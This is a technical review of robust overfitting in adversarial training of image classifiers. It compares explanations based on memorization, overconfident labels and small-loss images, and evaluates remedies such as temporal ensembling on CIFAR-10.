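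Lee and Chung's model has only two classes, so it cannot predict which classes a network will confuse, and Wang and colleagues' paired errors do not rule it out. One way to compare the two explanations directly would be to take the dog features that attacks added to training images of cats and add them to new images of dogs. If the network has learned a false mapping, training it past the learning-rate cut should make it classify more of those dogs as cats. If it has memorized noise, there is no reason to expect this.

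## Why would training end in memorization when a robust classifier exists?

In standard datasets, images from different classes differ by more than twice the perturbation budget, so robust classifiers should exist for them. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog were closer than that, an attacker could turn both into the same image, and no classifier could get both right. Class overlap therefore doesn't explain why adversarial training on CIFAR-10 ends with networks that withstand attacks on nearly all their training images but only about half of new ones.

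### The distance between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each CIFAR-10 image is from the nearest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distance was 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. A distance of 0.212 is about 54/255, and an attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255 in both images can bring them only 16/255 closer. MNIST, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet were also well separated, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy images.

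Yang and colleagues then proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart, and assign each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from every other class. If an attacker moves it by less than *r*, it stays less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from the others, so its assigned class does not change.

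Using this classifier requires knowing every possible image of each class. With only the training images, the closest substitute is to give each new image the label of its nearest training image, which works badly. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports what is almost certainly an error rate of 81.77% for this method on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would have an error rate of 90%. The paper's table labels the 81.77% as accuracy, but its text describes high error rates.

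As a practical demonstration, Yang and colleagues trained a network on both the training and test images of CIFAR-10, and it reached 99.99% robust accuracy on the test images. This result doesn't show that a network can learn a robust rule, because Dong and colleagues' TRADES network did almost as well on training images with random labels.

### Stored labels around the training images

A classifier can combine perfect robustness on its training images with high clean accuracy and almost no robustness on new images. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, construct one for two classes labelled +1 and −1:

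$$f_S(x) = f_{\text{clean}}(x)\Big(1 - \mathbb{1}\big[x \in \textstyle\bigcup_i B(x_i,\varepsilon)\big]\Big) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[x \in B(x_i,\varepsilon)\big]$$

The ball *B*(*x*ᵢ, ε) contains every image within the perturbation budget of training image *x*ᵢ. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. *f*-clean is an ordinary classifier, accurate but not robust. The full classifier gives the stored label inside a ball, where the first term vanishes, and *f*-clean's answer everywhere else.

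An attack on a training image can't leave that image's ball, so the classifier always returns the stored label. Li and Li assume that the classes are more than 2ε apart, so balls from different classes never overlap. The robust training error is therefore zero. Clean accuracy on new images is at least as high as the ordinary classifier's, since any new image inside a ball belongs to the same class as the training image at its centre. But if a new image is more than 2ε from every training image, an attack on it never reaches a ball. The label then comes from the ordinary classifier, which can't withstand the attack.

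The last step depends on new images being far from the training images, which separation between classes does not guarantee. Suppose that the images of one class are points on a line between 0 and 10, that the other class is far away, and that the budget is 0.5. The ordinary classifier is right except on ten slivers of the line, each 0.01 wide, centred at 0.5, 1.5, and so on up to 9.5. It classifies 99% of new points correctly, but its robust accuracy on them is zero because an attacker can move any point into a sliver. If the classifier also stores the labels of ten training points at the centres of the slivers, the balls around those points are intervals of length 1 that together cover the whole line, so the classifier becomes robust on every new point.

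This stops working as the number of dimensions grows. Covering a square with sides of length 10 takes 100 such balls, a cube takes 1,000, and a *d*-dimensional cube takes 10<sup>*d*</sup>. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so *d* is 3,072.

### Do the balls reach new images?

Counting balls in this way exaggerates the difficulty, because real images do not fill the space of possible pixel values and probably lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) shows that having fewer dimensions doesn't help much. An attacker can push an image off the surface in any of the remaining directions, so a robust classifier has to classify images correctly throughout a thick layer around the surface.

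They prove an upper bound on the share of this layer that balls around *n* training images can fill. For a two-dimensional surface of area *A*, with Euclidean distance, the bound simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{volume of the balls}}{\text{volume of the layer}} \le \frac{2}{d}\cdot\frac{n\pi\varepsilon^2}{A}.$$

The second fraction is the total area of *n* discs of radius ε divided by the area of the surface. If those two areas are equal, the balls fill at most 2/*d* of the layer, or 0.07% when *d* is 3,072. So every new image could be close to a training image, and an attacker could still use almost all of the surrounding space.

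CIFAR-10's training images are not even close to the new ones. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after giving the images random labels. A random label rules out only about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images as neighbours, so the result is close to the distance to the nearest training image of any class:

| Dataset | Budget | Test image to nearest training image, smallest | Average |
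|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.290 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.098 | 0.475 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.102 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.483 |

An attack on a test image can reach the ball around a training image only if the distance between the two images is at most twice the budget. On the first three datasets, even the smallest distance is larger than that. The ImageNet subset contains exact duplicates, but its average distance is nearly a hundred times the budget. Stored balls would therefore protect almost no test images. A single very different pixel is enough to put two similar pictures far apart under this measure, but the attacker's budget is defined by the same measure.

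Real adversarially trained networks do more than store balls around their training images. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network had a robust test accuracy of 0.00%, and adding stored balls would leave that roughly unchanged. Their adversarially trained network reached 43.51%, so it had learned something robust that applies to new images. Its robust accuracy on training images was about 93%. Stored balls could explain the gap of about 50 points between training and test accuracy, but they can't explain the 43.51% on test images.

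### The cost of memorizing and the cost of robustness

The stored-ball classifier matters for neural networks only if a network of reasonable size can represent it, and Li and Li prove that one can. For each training image, the network needs a part that computes the distance to that image and a few units that switch the stored label on when the distance is small. For *N* training images with *D* values each, this adds about *N* × *D* parameters to the ordinary classifier. For CIFAR-10 that is about 154 million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

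Real robustness can require a far larger network than memorization does. Li and Li prove that on some data distributions that meet all their assumptions, the robust test error stays above a fixed level for every network whose size is less than exponential in *D*. They suggest that this difference in size may be why adversarial training ends in memorization.

Kim and colleagues' bounds on the number of parameters a network needs to memorize robustly depend on ρ, the perturbation budget divided by half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. The distances Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 imply a ρ of about 0.3 with true labels and about 0.5 with random ones, both below the limit of 1.

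For ratios below 1/(5√*d*), where *d* is the number of input values, an earlier construction needed about *N* parameters. Kim and colleagues reduce this to about *Nd*^(1/4)ρ^(1/2) for ratios down to 1/(5*N*√*d*), if the network may make an arbitrarily small error. When ρ is above 1/2 and the budget applies to each colour value separately, some datasets need a first layer at least as wide as the smaller of *N* − 1 and *d*. For images with 3,072 values, the first layer of a fully connected network would then need at least 9.4 million weights. All these network sizes grow polynomially with the size of the data, so they are far smaller than an exponential size would be.

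The exponential size requirement applies to the worst distributions, however, and nobody has shown that natural images are among them. Comparing the sizes of the solutions also isn't enough to predict which one training will find, as the failure of PGD adversarial training on random labels illustrates.

Li and Li adversarially trained networks of different widths to test the effect of size. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34 with widening factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10 reached robust training accuracies of 64.19%, 79.82%, 97.37% and 99.57%. On MNIST, a small network trained at five sizes scored 11.7% at the three smallest, because it gave every digit the same label, and 99.3% and 99.5% at the two largest. Ordinary training could make the small versions accurate, so fitting images under attack evidently takes a larger network. But the abrupt jump may also mean that training made no progress in the small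 networks, since a network that only lacked capacity could probably still fit some of the digits.

As the networks grew, the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images stayed large at first, then gradually narrowed. Li and Li regard this as consistent with their theorems. But all of these networks are far from exponential in size, so the narrowing suggests that natural images are easier than the worst case. Bubeck and Sellke's work on a "universal law of robustness", which Li and Li cite, also links robust generalization to larger models.

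A shortage of data could keep a network of any size from becoming robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report that in 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved for a simple model with normally distributed data that robustness can take more examples than accuracy, by a factor that grows with √*d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, √*d* is about 55. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's geometric bound grows faster. For data on a flat surface with *k* dimensions, the number of examples needed to cover the layer around the surface with balls grows as (*d* − *k*) to the power *k*/2, while the number needed to cover the surface alone doesn't depend on *d*.

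Some methods don't need balls that cover the whole layer. For two parallel flat surfaces, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example can be robust with fewer examples than a method that is reliable only inside the balls, by a factor of at least 2 to the power *k*/2. How a method classifies points between its training images can therefore matter as much as how many images it has. But the nearest-neighbour error on CIFAR-10 is so high that pixel distance is clearly a poor guide for classifying the points between real images.

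When data is limited, many solutions fit the training images equally well, and a network of limited size may be unable to represent the robust ones. Li and Li point out that neither limit explains how training produces robust overfitting.

### Three phases of training

Li and Li studied the training process itself by analysing a small two-layer convolutional network on artificial data. As in Lee and Chung's model, each example has one signal patch and one or more patches of random noise, and the attacker can alter only the signal. The signal is a fixed direction *w*\* multiplied by the label and by a strength α. The attacker's budget ε is just below α, so an attack removes nearly all of the signal. Training minimizes a weighted mixture of the losses on clean and attacked examples.

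Two quantities describe what the network has learned:

$$U = \sum_r \langle w_r, w^*\rangle^q, \qquad V_i = \sum_r \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{noise}} \langle w_r,\, y_i x_i[j]\rangle^q$$

Here *w*ᵣ are the network's filters, *x*ᵢ[*j*] is patch *j* of training example *i*, and *q* is an odd power of at least 3 that comes from the network's activation function. *U* measures how well the filters match the true signal, and *V*ᵢ measures how well they match the noise in example *i*. Up to a constant factor, the network's score for the correct class is α^*q* *U* + *V*ᵢ without an attack and (α − ε)^*q* *U* + *V*ᵢ under attack.

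Training then goes through three phases:

1. The filters begin to match the signal, and *U* grows until the network classifies clean examples correctly.
2. The growth of *U* stalls. Clean examples now contribute little to the loss, and attacked examples contain too little signal to strengthen the filters much further.
3. The filters begin to match the noise. The attack leaves the noise patches unchanged, so fitting them is the easiest way to reduce the remaining loss. Each *V*ᵢ grows until the network also classifies every attacked training example correctly.

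Learning of the signal stalls because the attack sharply reduces the signal's contribution to the score. Suppose *q* is 3, the clean signal has strength α = 10, and the attack reduces it to 0.1. When *U* has reached 0.001, the signal contributes 10³ × 0.001 = 1 to the score of a clean example, but only 0.1³ × 0.001, or one millionth, under attack. The contribution falls by a factor of a million, although the signal is only a hundred times weaker, because the signal is cubed.

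The filters have not learned to match the noise in a new example, so under attack the network has almost no usable signal for classifying it. Li and Li prove that the clean test error and the robust training error both end close to zero, while the robust test error is at least about one half, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

In an experiment with 20 artificial training examples, the network reached 100% accuracy on those examples both with and without attacks. On new examples, it was 98.5% accurate without an attack and 17.5% accurate under one. *U* and *V* went through the three phases as predicted.

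The run illustrates the phases, but it doesn't show training missing a robust classifier, because no classifier could have been robust on new examples. Li and Li set the attack budget to 10, exactly the strength of the signal, whereas the theorem requires a slightly smaller budget. With a budget of 10, an attacker can erase the signal and make the two classes indistinguishable. Erasing the signal alone would also leave accuracy near 50%. The attack used in the test probably changed the noise patch as well, which the theorem doesn't allow.

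Real images also differ from the model in important ways. A budget of 8/255 barely weakens some of their many features, which is presumably how adversarially trained networks classify over 40% of new CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Unlike the model's pure noise, real backgrounds carry some information about the class, since frogs and ships tend to appear in different surroundings, and a real attacker can alter every pixel. The model may describe hard images better, because an attack can remove most of the evidence for their correct class. A network would then learn robust features from the easy images and start memorizing when only hard ones remain, which is the order Liu and colleagues observed.

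### Flat spots in a smooth function

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, found a milder form of the stored ball in a quite different setting, kernel regression, which fits a smooth function to data and approximates the training of very wide neural networks. They studied adversarial training as the budget approaches zero. Without regularization, the fitted function matches the label at each training point and is flat there, because any slope would let an attacker change the output.

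Flatness at the training points makes the function steeper between them. If two points one unit apart have labels 0 and 1, a straight line between them has a slope of 1, while a cubic curve that is flat at both ends reaches a slope of 1.5 in the middle. Zhang and Li show for several cases that adversarial training without regularization produces a larger Lipschitz constant, and larger errors on new data, than ordinary kernel regression.

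With a suitable amount of regularization, adversarial training did better than ordinary regression on both counts. Zhang and Li see early stopping as a form of regularization. In this setting, the trouble comes from fitting the attacked training data too exactly, not from the adversarial objective itself. Their analysis uses squared error and vanishingly small attacks, so it may not carry over to classifiers trained on attacks of size 8/255.

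### Overfitted networks that remain robust

A network can fit every training image under attack and still be robust on new ones. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that under certain conditions infinitely many networks can do both, reaching the lowest possible adversarial training loss even when some of the labels are wrong.

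A wrong label does only local damage in such a network. Under a budget for each colour value, the ball around a training image is a box with sides of length 2ε. If the network has stored a wrong label there, new images inside the box get the wrong answer. An attacker can also drag in any image up to ε outside it, which gives a box with sides of length 4ε. With *n* training images of *d* values each, Shi and colleagues bound the robust error, beyond that of the best possible robust classifier, by

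$$3\,C\,\big((4+c)\,\varepsilon\big)^d\, n,$$

where *C* measures how concentrated the images are and *c* is a positive number that can be as small as one likes. They also prove a lower bound of the same order, proportional to (4ε)^*d* *n*, for every network of this size that reaches the lowest training loss. The corresponding bound on the extra clean error involves 2ε instead of 4ε, so some gap between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable when labels are noisy.

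At a budget of 8/255, 4ε is about 0.125, and 0.125 to the power 3,072 has more than 2,700 zeros after the decimal point. A factor this small would make memorized errors harmless unless *C* were large enough to cancel it. The theorem assumes that images are spread through the space of pixel values without being too concentrated anywhere. If natural images instead lie close to a thin surface, *C* could be that large, or infinite.

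The budget must also be less than a sixth of the distance between the two closest training images. With random labels, Yang and colleagues found two differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images only 0.125 apart, and a sixth of that is about 5/255. The theorem therefore doesn't cover CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, although robust overfitted networks might still exist at that budget. Shi and colleagues expect CIFAR-10 to meet the condition, because distances in a space with so many dimensions can be close to 1.

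The theorem also assumes smooth data. The probability that an image belongs to a class must vary smoothly from image to image and always differ from one half by more than some margin ζ. The required number of parameters is roughly *n* plus ζ to the power −*d*/*s*, where *s* is the number of times the probability can be differentiated. With ζ = 0.1 and *d* = 3,072, the second term is about 1,200 if *s* is 1,000, but it has more than 300 digits if *s* is 10. Li and Li's exponential parameter requirement disappears only if the data are extremely smooth, and nobody knows how smooth natural image classes are in this sense.

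Shi and colleagues prove that these networks exist, but not that any training procedure finds them. Their networks and the stored-ball classifier can both perform perfectly on the training images. They differ in how they classify everything else, which the adversarial training loss doesn't measure.

Stored balls also cannot explain why robustness on new images declines. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, adding balls with correct labels never makes a classifier less robust. When an attack moves a new image into a ball, the training image at the ball's centre is within 2ε of the new image, so they share a class and the stored label is right. In principle, a network could keep the general rule from its most robust epoch and store the labels of the training images it still gets wrong, without becoming less robust. Real networks instead lose several points of robust accuracy. Either what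 they memorize affects images far outside the balls, as false mappings between classes would, or something else weakens the general rule at the same time.

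## Are hard examples the cause of the late decline?

Fitting hard images may cause the late decline in robustness on new images, but other explanations also match the timing. Some researchers attribute the decline to the labels instead of the images, and one group attributes it to images with a small loss, which seems to directly contradict the hard-example view. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, point out this apparent conflict and suggest that robust overfitting may have several causes.

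### Labels that are too confident

Dong and colleagues, who ran the random-label experiments, blame the late decline on one-hot labels, which give all the probability to one class. Suppose an attack moves a picture of a cat so close to the boundary with dogs that a sensible classifier would call it a cat with 60% probability. With a one-hot label, the loss is 0.51 at 60% and 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps pushing the network towards a confidence that the picture doesn't justify. With a target of 60% cat and 40% dog, the loss would be lowest at 60%.

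Their hypothesis is that the network memorizes such labels for hard images late in training, and that this causes robust overfitting. The dataset need not contain mistakes, because a label can be right for the clean image and still be a poor target for the attacked one.

As evidence, they report that robustness on new images did not decline with small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels should still suit the attacked images. They also trained two networks from different random starts and ranked the training images by each network's loss under attack. The two rankings had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85, meaning they ordered about 92% of image pairs the same way. Two networks of different designs gave a similar result.

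Most of the rival explanations would also predict these findings. A weak attack makes fewer images hard, and the agreement between networks shows that difficulty depends mainly on the image, not that its label is unsuitable. A better test keeps the hard images and changes only their labels. Lee and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 by lowering the target for the correct class from 1 to 0.9 on the hardest images and spreading the rest over the classes. Robust test accuracy rose about as much as when they removed those images, and clean accuracy fell less. The same change to easy images lowered robust accuracy. The labels of hard images therefore matter, but a softer label also makes the network fit an image less closely, so this test can't separate the effect of a bad label from the effect of fitting too closely.

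### Labels that an attack makes wrong

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) develops a similar idea into a theory. It describes an image's true label as a set of probabilities, such as 90% cat and 10% dog for an ambiguous picture. An attack changes those probabilities, but adversarial training gives the attacked image the same label as the clean one.

Their lemma states that the share of wrong labels in a training set is at least the average mismatch between the true label probabilities and the probabilities behind the assigned labels, minus an allowance for chance. The allowance is about 0.6 percentage points for 50,000 images at 95% confidence. Suppose every image in a training set is certainly a cat, and an attack lowers the true probability of "cat" to 90% for each one. The images all keep the label "cat", but about a tenth of labels drawn from the new true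 probabilities would be different. The training set therefore has about 10% label noise, even though each image changed only slightly.

A theorem applies this to an attacker who knows the true probabilities. Leaving out the allowance for chance, the share of wrong labels is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M.$$

Here *q* is the data quality, the average true probability of the assigned labels on the clean images. *L* limits how steeply the true probability changes near an image, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature. When the budget ε is small, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the images. This would explain why robust overfitting is mild at small budgets and on easy images.

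The guarantee disappears if the clean images are unambiguous, because *q* is then 1 and the first term is zero. The cat example is such a case, so it illustrates the idea, but the theorem doesn't cover it. A real attacker also has to use the network's probabilities instead of the true ones. Dong, Liu and Shang prove that the two are close when a few balls, each at least as large as the perturbation budget, can cover most of the training images. CIFAR-10 images are so far apart that a ball of the minimum size would rarely hold more than one. With balls of that size, the bound on the difference is above 1, the largest difference possible, so it guarantees nothing. Larger balls shrink one term of the bound but increase another.

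Their experiments are more persuasive. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. When the attack budget was 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted. Networks trained on the unaltered images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255, did not. So overfitting doesn't require an attack that keeps adapting to the network, and random noise alone doesn't produce it. But the false mappings that Wang and colleagues propose could produce the same result even if every label were still correct.

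Because of this theory, they also looked for double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. In ordinary training, double descent usually requires a lot of label noise. When they ran PGD adversarial training for far longer than usual, the robust test error of a WideResNet-28-5 began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. The error of a medium-sized network fell and then rose, and the error of a small one only fell. The resemblance to ordinary training with noisy labels suggests that adversarial training may involve label noise too, but it doesn't show where the noise comes from.

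### Removing images with a small loss

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) first examined the losses of individual training images under attack. At small budgets, where robustness doesn't decline, most images had a small loss, while at larger budgets the losses varied widely. To find out which images cause the decline, they removed some images from PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

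Removing images with a large loss at around epoch 100, just before the usual decline, did not stop robust test accuracy from falling. Excluding images with a small loss from the start of training eliminated the decline. The same happened on other datasets and with other network designs.

Yu and colleagues then divided the small-loss images into those whose loss was already small before the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 and those whose loss became small only afterwards. The damage came mainly from the second group. The researchers suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images becomes too weak to be useful, and that further training on those images does harm.

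Other removal experiments support the opposite conclusion. In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) scored each image by its learning stability, which is the share of epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack. Removing the least stable images ended the decline, at about 30% of CIFAR-10 for PGD adversarial training and about 50% for TRADES. Removing the same number of random images did not. The network gets low-stability images wrong for most of training, so they usually have a large loss.

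### Over-memorization

Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* that images fitted late also do the most harm in ordinary training. They use "over-memorization" to describe a network suddenly becoming confident about certain training images. This confidence lasts even if training continues without those images, and it makes the network worse on new ones.

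In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the share of images with a loss below 0.2, equivalent to a probability above 82% for the correct class, jumped by 20% after the first learning-rate cut. Lin and colleagues then continued training without some of these images:

| Small-loss images removed after the cut | Final test error |
|---|---|
| None | 4.84% |
| All | 4.63% |
| Those with a small loss before the cut | 5.57% |
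| Those whose loss became small after the cut | 4.42% |

The improvement from 4.84% to 4.42% is small but agrees with Yu and colleagues' result. After the removal, the average loss on the images fitted late rose by only 0.01, less than on the others. Lin and colleagues interpret this as unusually persistent memory of those images. It could also mean that the network had learned patterns that cover these images and no longer needed to train on them. That would be the opposite of memorization in Feldman's sense. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training new networks without these images from the start.

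In adversarial training, the number of images with a small loss also jumped as robust overfitting began. The images with the smallest loss under attack were mostly those with the smallest loss when clean, with an overlap of about 90%. Lin and colleagues could therefore select images by their clean loss. They removed the small-loss images and tested the network with PGD and with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The table shows robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, together with a method by Yu and colleagues that keeps the images but multiplies any small loss until it reaches a set minimum:

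| Training | PGD, best | PGD, end | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images (Lin and colleagues) | 52.33 | 45.16 | 48.02 | 42.70 |
| Small-loss images removed | 55.48 | 52.52 | 42.87 | 32.90 |
| All images (Yu and colleagues) | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| Small losses scaled up | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |

Removing small-loss images prevented more than half of the decline in robust accuracy measured with PGD, but it roughly doubled the decline measured with AutoAttack, from about five points when the network trained on all the images to ten. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from making the network harder for PGD to attack without making it more robust. Scaling up the losses stopped the decline under both attacks, but left the network far less robust to AutoAttack than ordinary PGD adversarial training did.

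These results weaken the claim that small-loss images cause the decline, but don't refute it. Yu and colleagues also tried raising small losses by perturbing the network's weights during training. Accuracy under AutoAttack then peaked at 50.70% and ended at 50.32%, so keeping losses from becoming very small can prevent a real decline.

### What counts as a hard image?

These studies conflict partly because they measure difficulty differently. Liu and colleagues average an image's loss under attack over the whole of training. Learning stability and Lee and colleagues' score are counts of how often the network gets the image right or wrong, whatever the margin. Yu and colleagues use the current loss, which can change from one epoch to the next. Feldman's memorization value is computed by comparing networks trained with and without the image, and doesn't depend on how the image fared during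 training.

Four invented images show how far these measures can diverge. Suppose that training lasts 200 epochs, with a learning-rate cut halfway through:

| Image | Loss before the cut | Loss after the cut | Average loss | Correct under attack if left out of training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Learned late | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.05 | Yes |
| Memorized late | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.65 | No |
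| Never fitted | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.8 | No |

The image that the network memorizes late is hard as measured by its average loss, but it counts as a small-loss image after the cut. The image that the network never fits is the hardest by the same measure, but its memorization value is about zero.

The harmful small-loss images in Yu and colleagues' experiment could therefore be the same images as the memorized hard ones. This is an inference, since Yu and colleagues did not measure average losses or memorization values for those images. Liu and colleagues' finding that the harder groups of images improve fastest late in training partly supports it. If so, the images whose loss becomes small after the cut should include many that rank as hard. But the small-loss images can also include ones like the image learned late, which the network would get right without training on them.

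The inference doesn't explain why removing large-loss images failed to stop the decline. An image like the one memorized late has a large loss just before the cut, so it should have been removed. The removal may have been too narrow. Yu and colleagues removed images within particular ranges of loss, and many of the images the network later memorized may have had middling losses. Dong, Liu and Shang had to remove about 30% of the training set to stop the decline, and smaller removals only partly prevented it. The loss in a single epoch also measures difficulty less reliably than a score based on all of training.

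Excluding small-loss images also amounts to early stopping for each image separately, because the network stops training on an image whenever its loss falls below a threshold and can resume if the loss rises again. In their training method, Yu and colleagues set the threshold for CIFAR-10 at 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the correct class. A network that trains on an image only while its loss is above such a threshold never fits any image closely, whether easy or hard. The experiment suggests that close fitting is necessary for the decline, but it doesn't show that easy images cause it.

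These differences don't explain all of the disagreement. Images that the network learns late through patterns shared with other images should be harmless if memorization causes the decline, but as damaging as memorized images if a small loss is itself the problem. The removal experiments also don't show whether a hard image does harm because its content is unusual or because its label is too confident.

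### Why does ordinary training hardly overfit?

Explanations borrowed from ordinary training, such as memorization of random labels or double descent, must also explain why ordinary networks hardly overfit even though they too can memorize. Wang and colleagues began with this objection.

This is a strong objection to the idea that the ability to memorize is enough to cause the decline. It is a weaker objection to explanations based on labels, because an image that hasn't been attacked still matches its label. Memorization in ordinary training might also do damage that clean accuracy doesn't reveal, as fitting wrong labels did in Sanyal and colleagues' experiment with noisy copies of two digits.

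Wang and colleagues found that the decline becomes milder at budgets above about 10/255. This is harder to reconcile with the label explanations, since a stronger attack should make the labels less suitable and the decline worse. At large budgets, the network may be unable to fit the unsuitable labels closely enough for them to do much harm.

Tian and Mao looked for the difference between ordinary and adversarial training in the attacked images, which change as the network changes. They saved checkpoints of a network during PGD adversarial training and used each one to attack the training and test images. They then trained a new network from scratch in the ordinary way on each attacked training set and tested it on the matching attacked test set. Between the 80th and 120th checkpoints, as robust overfitting began, the new networks' test error rose from 3.6% to 23.89% on CIFAR-10 and from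 19% to 48.99% on CIFAR-100. On MNIST, where they saw no robust overfitting, the error stayed low.

The new network starts from random weights, so it can't have inherited anything that the old one memorized. Tian and Mao conclude that the attacked images become harder to generalize from, and find that the attacks become smaller but more varied in direction. However, the saved network had trained on the training images and not on the test images. Once it has memorized the training images, its attacks on them may differ systematically from its attacks on test images, and a network trained on one kind would then do badly on the other. The rise in error could therefore result from memorization rather than a separate cause. To check this, one could split the training set, train the attacked network on one half and use only the other half for the new network. If the error still rose, memorization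 of particular images could not explain it.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A more decisive experiment would compare images that the network memorizes late with images that it merely learns late. It could work like this:

1. Run PGD adversarial training on about 100 networks, each with a random 70% of CIFAR-10, and estimate each image's memorization value under attack, as Feldman and Zhang did for ordinary training. The standard error would be at most about 0.11.
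2. Take the images whose loss becomes small only after the learning-rate cut. Form one group with high memorization values and another with values near zero. Match the groups for size, class and loss just before the cut.
3. Save one network just before the cut and continue training several copies of it. Remove the memorized group for one copy, the learned group for another and the same number of random images for a third. Train a fourth copy on all the images.
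4. Measure how far each copy's robust accuracy on test images falls from its peak, using AutoAttack.

If memorizing hard images causes the decline, removing the memorized group should reduce it far more than removing the learned group. If images with a small loss cause the decline regardless of why their loss is small, removing either group should reduce it by about the same amount.

A fifth copy could test the label explanations by keeping the memorized group but giving those images less confident labels. To confirm that the network still memorizes the images, the researchers would have to check that otherwise identical networks trained without them get them wrong under attack. If the decline shrinks anyway, the confident labels were the cause. If it persists, memorizing the images does harm even with suitable labels. If removing either group makes no more difference than removing random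 images, the cause is probably something that affects all the training images, such as how closely a network fits them once the learning rate is low.

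## Does preventing memorization produce a robust network?

Researchers have designed remedies for most of the proposed causes of robust overfitting. Several nearly eliminate the decline in robust test accuracy late in training, but they do less to improve robustness itself. Even a large network trained with one of the best remedies on only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images correctly classifies just 56% of test images under AutoAttack.

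Early stopping, which Rice and colleagues recommended, changes only the point at which training ends. Other remedies change the labels, the weight given to each image, or the balance between the trainer and the attacker. Adding training images has raised robust accuracy far more than any of these.

### Temporal ensembling

Dong and colleagues blame the decline on one-hot labels, so their remedy stops the network from becoming too confident about attacked images. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each clean training image and updates it once per epoch:

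$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1-\eta)\, f_\theta(x_i)$$

They set η to 0.9, so the newest prediction counts for 10% of the average. The training objective then penalizes any difference between the prediction for the attacked image and this average:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} \Big\{ L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) + w\, \|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat p_i\|_2^2 \Big\}$$

Here $\hat p_i$ is the average rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one, and the weight *w* rises gradually to 30.

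Suppose the average for a difficult image is 60% cat and 40% dog. If the network raises its confidence in "cat" from 60% to 99% on the attacked image, the cross-entropy falls by 0.50, but the penalty grows to 30 × (0.39² + 0.39²), or about 9.1. The sum of the two is lowest when the confidence is about 61%. For an easy image, the average is already close to the one-hot label, so the penalty has little effect. The average can still drift upwards if the network grows more confident about the clean image, so the method slows label memorization but doesn't prevent it entirely.

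Dong and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary PGD adversarial training, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell 7.72 points, from 52.64% at the best epoch to 44.92% at the end of training. With temporal ensembling, it fell 0.96 points, from 55.79% to 54.83%.

They also compared it with four other methods. Label smoothing lowers the target confidence equally for all images. Self-adaptive training mixes each label with the network's past predictions. Distillation with weight averaging trains the network to match the softer predictions of other networks and averages its weights over time. In co-teaching, two networks choose training images for each other, to filter out those with bad labels. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent:

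| Method | Best epoch | End of training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

Temporal ensembling has the highest peak, but two other methods finish slightly higher. Dong and colleagues attribute co-teaching's weaker result to the training images it discards. The four methods that largely stop the decline work quite differently but finish within 1.4 points of one another, just under 50%.

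### The decline and the gap

Temporal ensembling raised the final accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.78 points, from 41.84% to 49.62%. Stopping ordinary training at its best epoch would have gained 5.90 of those points. Temporal ensembling is therefore about two points better than early stopping, and an attacker can still fool the network on half of the test images.

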